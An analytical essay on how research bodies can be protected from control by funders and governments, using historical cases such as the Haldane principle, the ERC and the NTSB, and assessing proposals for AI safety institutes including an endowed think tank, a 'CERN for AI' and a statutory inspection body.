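Governments seldom endow research, because they want to decide each year how much to spend. Britain limits ministers' control through the Haldane principle, under which they set the overall budget but leave the choice of individual projects to researchers. The principle is named after Lord Haldane, who wrote a report on the organisation of government in 1918, though the historian David Edgerton has argued that politicians attached his name to the idea only in the 1960s.

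The Haldane principle had no legal force until the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. The act defines it as the view that decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must have regard to the principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research grants. This duty is weak because a minister can consider the principle and still give something else more weight.

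The principle also covers only individual proposals. It stops a minister from rejecting a chemist's proposal, but not from cutting funding for chemistry, moving millions of pounds from one subject to another or announcing a new programme.

Rules that stop ministers from interfering with grants do not always cover appointments. In October 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly accused two members of a UKRI advisory group on equality of expressing extremist views, and UKRI suspended the group. An investigation found no evidence against them. Donelan withdrew her claim about one of them, and the government paid that researcher £15,000 in damages. No minister had interfered with a grant, but other academics could see that joining an advisory group might expose them to similar accusations.

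### Who appoints the people who choose?

The European Research Council, which funds scientists across Europe, gives its governing scientists more protection. A committee of independent experts finds candidates for its 22-member Scientific Council, and the European Commission appoints them for four years, renewable once. Their terms are staggered, so a new Commission cannot replace all the members at once. The Scientific Council chooses the panels that judge applications, and scientists propose their own subjects.

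In early 2020 the council's new president, Mauro Ferrari, wanted a special programme on Covid-19. The other members refused because the council did not reserve money for chosen subjects, and pointed out that it was already supporting many relevant projects. In March all 19 active members asked him to resign, complaining also that he had neglected the job, and he left in April. The episode shows that members whose positions are secure can defend a rule firmly. Other parts of the EU's research programme funded urgent work on the virus, which weakens the objection that the members were too strict in an emergency.

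Staggered terms only slow down a determined government. The Commission still makes the formal appointments, and the EU's governments and parliament set the budget. Scientists who choose one another may also favour their friends, as the Paris academicians did. Conflict-of-interest rules help with this, although those ARIA applied to its departing chair relied partly on his own judgement.

### A legal right to see the evidence

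None of these arrangements helps researchers study what a company keeps private. Accident investigators have the best answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter the site of a plane crash, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas. It has five members with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. It cannot fine anybody or make rules, and people suing for damages cannot use its official reports as evidence, so companies have less to fear from being frank with it.

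The NTSB depends on companies for expertise. An aircraft maker usually joins the investigation as a "party", because its engineers know the aircraft best, but NTSB staff write the analysis. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board's chair told the Senate that Boeing had not named the 25 people on the team that worked on such panels. Boeing supplied the names shortly afterwards. In June the NTSB said Boeing had broken the rules by discussing the investigation with reporters, and stopped sharing its findings with the company. In AI testing, by contrast, the company decides what the investigator may see.

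Even investigators with subpoena power cannot obtain records that don't exist. Boeing could find no record of who had removed the panel in its factory, and it had recorded over the security video. A law on access therefore also needs to require record-keeping. The investigators also depend on politicians for their jobs and money. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. The White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, but Congress gave it $14 million for 2026, according to AIHA (2026), a professional association for workplace health.

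### Founders leave their preferences in the rules

A body's procedures can favour some groups over others even when they seem neutral. In a 1987 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how American politicians use procedures to control government agencies. Politicians cannot watch an agency all the time, and punishing it after a bad decision takes time and effort. It is easier to write procedures at the start that favour the groups they want to help. For example, a law can require a manufacturer to prove that a chemical is safe, or require the regulator to prove that it is dangerous. An agency that faithfully follows whichever law it is given will ban far more chemicals under the first. The procedures continue to have this effect after the politicians who wrote them have left office.

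The theory probably overstates politicians' foresight. Steven Balla tested it in 1998 on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors and found little sign that the public comment procedure had helped the doctors whom the law was meant to favour. But the theory is a useful warning about research bodies, whose founders also have preferences. Wallsten concludes that founders' choices about the board, appointments and research mandate will matter more than any later declaration of independence.

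HEI fits this description. The EPA and the carmakers gave themselves a joint say over the board and defined the subject as the health effects of vehicle emissions. People who lived beside busy roads had no equivalent say, despite having the most to gain from the research. HEI now consults environmental groups and others on its plans, but it does not need their agreement to appoint a board member. The founders' procedures served two powerful parties well, which may be why both kept paying.

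### Who checks a body that answers to nobody?

A good objection to all these safeguards is that nobody can correct a research body that does bad work if no funder can cut its money or replace its leaders. The Carnegie Institution of Washington had a large endowment from the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and respected scientists in charge. From 1918 it ran the Eugenics Record Office, which collected family histories of doubtful quality and campaigned for laws to sterilise people whom its staff considered unfit. In 1935 a visiting committee found the records useless for studying human heredity, but the institution did not close the office until the end of 1939.

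Outside review did work, but it came only after 17 years and took another four to have its full effect. A founder can do better by fixing the dates of reviews in advance and requiring the trustees to publish the reviewers' report with a reply. HEI had an early outside review. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), which Congress requested when HEI was six years old, examined its structure, the credibility of its research, its cost, and whether it had reduced disputes between the government and carmakers. The last question is especially good because it tests whether HEI had achieved what its founders wanted.

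Reviewers also need protection, because a funder that chooses them can use external review as another way to control appointments. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its grants from its advisory committees, citing a conflict of interest, but did not bar scientists employed by the industries it regulated. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020. In 2018 the agency also disbanded a panel of experts on particle pollution. Many of the panel's former members met anyway the next year and recommended a stricter limit, but the EPA was free to ignore them.

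Another approach is to set points at which support ends or comes up for review. The US National Science Foundation supports its Science and Technology Centers for at most ten years. Germany's Max Planck Society appoints directors until they retire, then considers whether to continue the department's subject. Outside scientists also assess its institutes every few years. These checks have not prevented every abuse, and in 2018 young researchers at two institutes complained of bullying by directors.

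Wallsten suggests that a policy institute should change or close if its work has not informed any decision after five years. That is reasonable for a body that exists to advise officials, but not for slow science such as Perutz's work on haemoglobin. A closing date also gives power to whoever can extend it, and staff may grow cautious as it approaches. It is safer to set the date for a programme than for the whole institution, and to have outside scientists judge the programme by criteria that everyone knew at the start.

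The table compares these safeguards with the four levers through which a funder or company can control research.

| Safeguard | Funding | Appointments | Publication | Access to material | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment or irrevocable trust | Strong, once the donor has paid | Only if the donor does not choose trustees | Indirect | None | The capital runs out, or trustees neglect bad work |
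| Opposed co-funders | Partial | Partial, if both must agree on the board | Indirect | None | One leaves, or their interests converge |
| Arm's-length grants | Protects single grants, not the total | None | Indirect | None | Ministers cut or redirect the whole budget |
| Scientists appointed for staggered terms | Partial, through the choice of grants | Strong | Indirect | None | Members favour friends, or a government waits |
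| Guaranteed publication | None | None | Strong for finished work | None | The funder ends the work early |
| Legal right to data or sites | None | None | None without a separate duty to publish | Strong | Nobody kept the records, or politicians cut the investigator's budget |
| External review and closing dates | Can weaken protection near a deadline | Exposes poor leadership | Exposes suppressed or weak work | None | The funder picks the reviewers |

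## How well would the proposed homes for AI safety research resist control?

The founders of a new research body have to combine several safeguards and accept some gaps. Recent proposals do this in different ways. One would house fourteen scholars who never examine an AI model, and another would buy 200,000 of the most advanced AI chips.

### Fourteen scholars and an endowment

Wallsten, who heads a Washington think tank called the Technology Policy Institute, wants a freestanding institute to study whether and how governments should control the development of advanced AI. Ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers would work there permanently, and 20 to 30 visitors a year would stay for three to six months. It would cost about $12 million a year, or 4.8% of the $250 million endowment he proposes. Wallsten hopes frontier developers will provide the money under his rules, which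 give donors no control. He would put the institute far from Washington and Brussels to spare researchers the constant pressure to network in those cities.

The scholars would try to give officials a shared vocabulary for AI, as RAND did for nuclear weapons. They would also model competition between developers, investigate governance failures and assess every year whether companies' safety policies constrain them. They would have no access to companies' models or training data, but Wallsten thinks they would not need it. Nuclear strategists worked out deterrence without handling uranium, because they only had to know what the bombs could do and what the governments that owned them wanted.

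Wallsten designed the institute to avoid the ways he thinks existing bodies fail. He argues that new government bodies are politically fragile, and those that survive become hard to reform. University centres depend on their hosts' priorities. Industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus, and a body with one donor can collapse if that donor leaves. Organisations of all kinds also tend to favour work they can finish and count. He overstates the fragility of government bodies when he says Britain's institute suffered a similar fate to the American one, because the British one kept working on alignment and autonomous systems after its name changed.

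Money and independence would not be enough either. Wallsten cites a 2004 study by Diana Rhoten of six interdisciplinary university centres, most of which had adequate funding and motivated researchers. The researchers mostly worked as loosely connected individuals rather than as teams with a defined problem.

He also lists reasons why his plan might be wrong. Research that leads to heavier regulation could entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. Controlling AI might require controlling computing in general, which may be impossible. Governments could adapt existing models, such as aviation safety rules, or rely on several specialised bodies instead of a single new one. The problem is also hard to define, which may mean there is no single problem for an institute to solve.

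Wallsten replies that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while lacking a necessary one could cost far more. This is true, but the same argument would justify almost any cheap institute. Money is also not the main constraint, since Coefficient Giving alone could pay for dozens of such institutes. A better test is whether these scholars would achieve more together than in their present jobs, especially as Wallsten admits that few people are qualified.

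The endowment is also uncertain. Wallsten's detailed budget includes no endowment income and relies on foundations, government grants and membership fees. The Santa Fe Institute's founders wanted $300 million, and forty years later the institute still runs regular deficits. An institute that opened on annual donations would lack its main protection against control for years.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

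CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2025 Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute, which studies international governance, counted fourteen prominent proposals for a "CERN for AI". The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* and the discussion below it explain that people use the label for quite different things: a public rival to commercial laboratories, an international body that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build the most advanced AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposed his own version but was unsure whether to keep using the term.

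The most detailed plan is *CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It estimated in 2024 that a European laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The central estimate of €31.5 billion includes €24.5 billion for buildings, chips and the connections between chips, and €4.5 billion to pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. The laboratory would pursue three to ten approaches to trustworthy AI that companies neglect, on the theory that companies mostly copy one another.

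*Building CERN for AI*, which the same think tank published in 2025 under its new name, the Centre for Future Generations, proposes rules for running the laboratory. Political representatives of the member countries would form the board, and companies could only advise it. Programme directors would have wide freedom for five to seven years, subject to reviews at agreed points. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, to stop the laboratory from shifting towards quick commercial results. The board could suspend or expel a member that leaked technology or obstructed the mission.

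### How CERN came about

After the Second World War, many of Europe's physicists were leaving for the United States. Official histories of CERN emphasise Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate whose proposal for a shared laboratory was read out at a conference in December 1949. Konrad Seifert, who calls his own account close to propaganda, gives more credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi. Amaldi had wanted a shared particle accelerator for years, and he travelled around Europe persuading governments to pay for one.

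The American physicist Isidor Rabi helped by proposing a resolution in June 1950 that committed UNESCO to support regional laboratories. Seifert thinks American officials backed him because a laboratory without nuclear reactors would tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Eleven countries signed an agreement in 1952, but the founding members did not finish ratifying the convention until 1954, more than four years after the conference.

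If Seifert is right, CERN stayed out of military research partly because this suited a foreign military power. Particle physics also had no immediate use as a weapon or a product, so governments lost little by sharing the results. They would find it much harder to share an AI system that could attack computer networks or earn billions of euros.

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features. A treaty protects it, its money is public and long-term, and each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body. CERN also concentrates people and equipment in one place, and visiting scientists take home what they learn. But its funding is no longer purely public. *They Divide Particles for a living* reports that in December 2025 private donors pledged close to $1 billion for its next machine.

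The European Commission has so far answered the demand for a CERN for AI with something much smaller, a "virtual institute" called RAISE that links existing laboratories across the continent. According to Science|Business's *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, its core is a €107 million series of grant calls, about one three-hundredth of the think tank's estimate. In June, ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) described it as still a pilot. In September, Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and other researchers were proposing a European centre.

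### A national institute with a legal right to models

Another design builds on the proposal by British MPs for a law on access to models. Parliament or the US Congress would create an institute by statute and give it the right to examine advanced models before release. To be useful, that right would have to cover training records, internal tests and models that a company keeps for its own use. The law would also require companies to keep records and the institute to publish its findings, and would give board members staggered terms.

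No country has combined these elements. Britain lacks the legal right, the EU lacks a separate institute, and the American bill might not protect the centre's findings. Funding is the hardest part to protect. One solution is a levy on developers at a rate fixed by law, much as Britain's financial regulator is funded by fees from the firms it supervises. Ministers could not then cut the annual budget in response to an unwelcome finding, and a company could not withhold its share.

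*A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* argues that governments should first agree on "red lines" that no AI developer may cross, then create an international body to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials. Its author thinks AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, and expects a new public laboratory to end up two or three generations behind the leading companies. The author is right that research alone will not restrain a company, but inspectors would still need reliable tests to enforce the red lines.

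### Many small groups with shared standards

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an online essay, proposes starting with small collaborations in which researchers from different disciplines work on a problem that is useful to all of them. One example is a single assumption in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A physicist might study the assumption, an engineer test it and an official decide how much to rely on it. As these groups learned to understand one another, they would combine into larger ones and eventually ask governments to pay for shared equipment.

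The essay contrasts this with the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, in which governments set one narrow goal. Its author fears that an AI accident could prompt a similar project with the wrong goal, and thinks companies already narrow the field. Their fellowships and access programmes give outsiders reasons to work on problems as the companies define them. The author also says independent researchers can mostly afford to study only models about the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. This claim is out of date, because they can now download models only months behind the leading ones.

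A focused research organisation hires a full-time team to solve one well-defined problem within a few years. It could produce what loose collaborations find hard to build, such as a large dataset or software that no professor has time to maintain. Centre for Future Generations staff propose such teams for work that is sensitive or needs long collaboration, alongside grants to researchers elsewhere. Because the organisation is temporary, it has less reason to invent work to justify its existence, but its staff will soon need new jobs and may hesitate to offend the next funder.

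Small groups would need some common rules to function as a field. They could use compatible tests, publish negative results and refuse any access agreement that let a company veto their findings. A company can easily replace one evaluator that refuses its terms, but it would struggle to replace all of them if they held to the same rules.

### Four shocks

Suppose all four bodies have been running for three years. The endowed institute has received its $250 million, the European laboratory has its chips, and the national institute has its legal rights. The small groups have agreed on common rules but get most of their money from one donor, as many nonprofits do now. The table shows the likely result of four shocks.

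| Design | Hostile government | Company withdraws access | Main funder changes its mind | Drift towards what is easy to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed institute | Survives, with fewer official readers | Survives, because it has no access to lose | Survives | Vulnerable |
| CERN for AI | Can lose one member, but not its chip supply | Survives on its own models | Fails within a few years | Partly protected |
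| Statutory institute | Vulnerable to its own government | Survives where the law applies | Survives only if the law fixes its income | Very vulnerable |
| Small groups | Most survive if they are in several countries | Weakened, but can study open models | Many fail together | Some resist if their funders differ |

Suppose first that a new government decides safety research is holding back its AI industry. It could leave the statutory institute without a director and cut any budget it controls, but to abolish the institute it would have to pass a law, which is harder than revoking an executive order the way Trump did. The endowed institute has no grant to cancel, though officials could ignore its papers. The European laboratory could continue if it lost one member, but the plan relies on Nvidia chips, so a hostile US government could block the next purchase. The small groups could move work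 abroad, as the cryptographers did with some of their meetings.

Next, a leading developer stops outsiders from examining its new models. The endowed institute carries on as before. The statutory institute can go to court if the company operates in its country, but a foreign company might stop selling its models there. The small groups can no longer test the most advanced models, and some may accept worse terms to regain access. The European laboratory can still study its own models, but if these have fallen behind, its findings may not apply to the most advanced ones.

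In the third case the main funder leaves. The endowed institute survives only because its donors have already paid. Under Wallsten's alternative budget, the $800,000 a year set aside for emergencies would cover less than four weeks of spending. The European laboratory is more exposed to losing its funder, though it looks much richer, because its chips last only about four years. Replacing €13 billion of them would cost more than €3 billion a year at the plan's prices. The small groups would fail together if the same donor had paid for most of them, in which case they would spread the risk less than they seem to.

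The last shock is drift, in which staff choose work that produces a number by the end of the year without anyone telling them to. This is most dangerous for the statutory institute, because politicians will ask how many models it has tested. The European laboratory's reserved quarter for foundational research helps, provided that managers do not relabel product development as foundational. Wallsten considers drift the hardest problem and has no complete solution. His five-year test of usefulness could itself push scholars towards questions that officials are already asking. The small groups may resist drift best if they have several funders, because someone can usually afford to pursue an unfashionable idea.

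### Independence or access?

The endowed institute withstands the first three shocks well, largely because it gives up access to models. How much this limits its research depends on the question. Wallsten cites researchers who analysed OpenAI's published policy on dangerous abilities and found that it let the chief executive override safety decisions. Anyone could discover this by reading it carefully, but only someone with inside evidence could find out whether the chief executive had ever overridden one. Without such evidence, a yearly review of company policies would mostly assess what companies had promised.

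Companies cannot easily withhold some kinds of evidence from researchers. Wallsten wants researchers to study how much inspectors could learn from chip sales, cloud computing firms' records and the electricity used in large training runs. This evidence could show that a company was training a very large model, but not whether the model would deceive its users.

Dividing the work makes more sense than giving it all to one body. An institute with legal rights of inspection could collect evidence and publish as much as possible, and an endowed institute could criticise both the companies and the inspectors. The endowed institute's scholars would still depend on others to decide what to release, but they could say openly that a report left out something important without risking their salaries or their next inspection.

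### One centre or several?

The case for one large centre is strongest when researchers need expensive equipment. Researchers at the International Center for Future Generations argue for at most five campuses because chips must exchange data very quickly while training a model, and spreading them across every member country would waste much of their computing power. A central site also brings scarce experts together. The think tank later argued in *RAISE the bar* that Europe should balance centralised and decentralised approaches, which would let universities in many countries take part.

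The case for a single institute is weaker when it comes to producing ideas. Wallsten says nuclear strategy came mainly from one institute, and that a young field needs to gather its few experts before it can spread them out. But some of the leading strategists worked elsewhere, and RAND's record in Vietnam shows why outside critics are valuable. There is even more reason to support competing groups when a field's members disagree about what the problem is. A group that finds a favoured method does not work can say so more easily if its members' jobs do not depend on that method.

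Concentrating money on equipment can also provoke opposition from other scientists. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* recalls that physicists in other fields testified to Congress in the 1990s against the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American accelerator, because they feared for their own funding. The essay attributes Congress's decision to cancel the project mostly to their testimony, although its rising cost also mattered. A €30 billion laboratory would meet similar opposition from researchers who could use the money elsewhere.

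### Who should be able to overrule the researchers?

Centre for Future Generations researchers would give politicians control of the board of their proposed European laboratory, because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and would rather have them do it openly. The board would set strategy and leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leaders, roughly as the European Space Agency does. The researchers rightly point out that under ordinary public oversight, officials often track every small expense in a project without asking why the larger programme was started. But their own design has a similar weakness at board level, because governments that pay for a laboratory will want contracts and jobs for their own countries.

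Hoos and Irgens prefer CERN's arrangement, in which every member state sends a scientist as well as a political delegate. The scientist can challenge a colleague's claim that a favoured project is technically necessary, and the political delegate can explain what voters will accept. This seems better than a board of political delegates alone, although a government that appoints both can still pick a compliant scientist.

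Wallsten proposes a more insulated institute. He criticises RAND for having had great influence without democratic oversight, yet his institute would answer mainly to its trustees. He would limit the danger by giving it no power to make rules and by having outsiders review its work. Those safeguards are probably enough for a fourteen-person institute that writes papers, but they would not be enough for a laboratory that built some of the world's most powerful AI systems, or for inspectors who could enter a company's offices.

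The public also needs a say in setting up any of these bodies. If frontier developers provide Wallsten's endowment, they may influence the choice of the first trustees even without seats on the board. An independent committee could nominate the trustees before the donors pay, and the public could comment on the names. That would not slow the project much, because the founders could raise money at the same time.

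### Is there time for an institution that takes years to build?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If Wallsten's institute started in early 2027, it would have only three or four resident scholars in its first year and would reach full strength in its fourth or fifth, around 2031. A treaty organisation could take as long as CERN did just to be set up.

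Some designs are quicker to set up. The Centre for Future Generations would make its laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a kind of public-private partnership under EU law, because the EU's supercomputing programme began work in that form ten months after the Commission proposed it. The laboratory would then have no treaty like the one that Hoos and Irgens consider essential to CERN's stability. Hiring may take longer than the legal work. The supercomputing programme had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, and the laboratory would need 3,000. Small groups can start much sooner, as Resolution's quick grant showed.

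If the shortest forecasts are right, existing bodies matter most, and new money is best spent securing their access and staff now. But forecasts can be wrong, and a government may choose to slow development, partly so that safety researchers can catch up. Even if AI systems replace human AI researchers in 2027, someone will still have to decide whether to trust the results, who may see them and what to do about them. An institution with a reputation for honest judgement would be more useful then, and that reputation takes more than a few weeks to build.

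The legal protections can therefore last for decades while the research plans stay short. A new AI model may make a list of research topics obsolete, but not a right of access or an endowment. Even the European plan's programmes of five to seven years look too long for much AI research. Founders could review each programme every year and move money quickly, as long as outside scientists make the decision and funders cannot use the review to stop unwelcome work.

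### Money for people or money for computers?

AI research agents also change what a safety institute should buy. Wallsten budgeted $3 million a year for his fourteen scholars and only $300,000, under 3% of the total budget, for computing and data. He reasoned that most of the work would need good data and ordinary statistics, and that equipment bought too early often goes to waste. The second point still holds, since a new model can make last year's purchase obsolete. But if agents can run hundreds of simulations or check thousands of documents, a scholar with a tiny computing budget will get much less done than one with a large one.

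Moving the $1.5 million set aside for visitors into computing would multiply the institute's computing budget by six. But visitors return to universities and government departments, where they explain the work, defend it and hire people who understand it. Agents cannot easily replace them in that role. A field that cut these posts to buy computing might produce more results but have fewer readers, which would be worse overall for research that needs public trust.

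Spending more on computing can also make researchers more dependent on the companies they study. A salary gives a scholar some freedom to choose her tools, but if her computing budget is tied to one company's models, that company can change the price, the rules or the model itself. Its agent might also be poor at finding faults in systems trained the same way. An institute can reduce these risks by using agents from several developers and repeating important work with an open-weight model on machines it controls. This costs more than buying everything from the best supplier, so founders should budget for it from the start.
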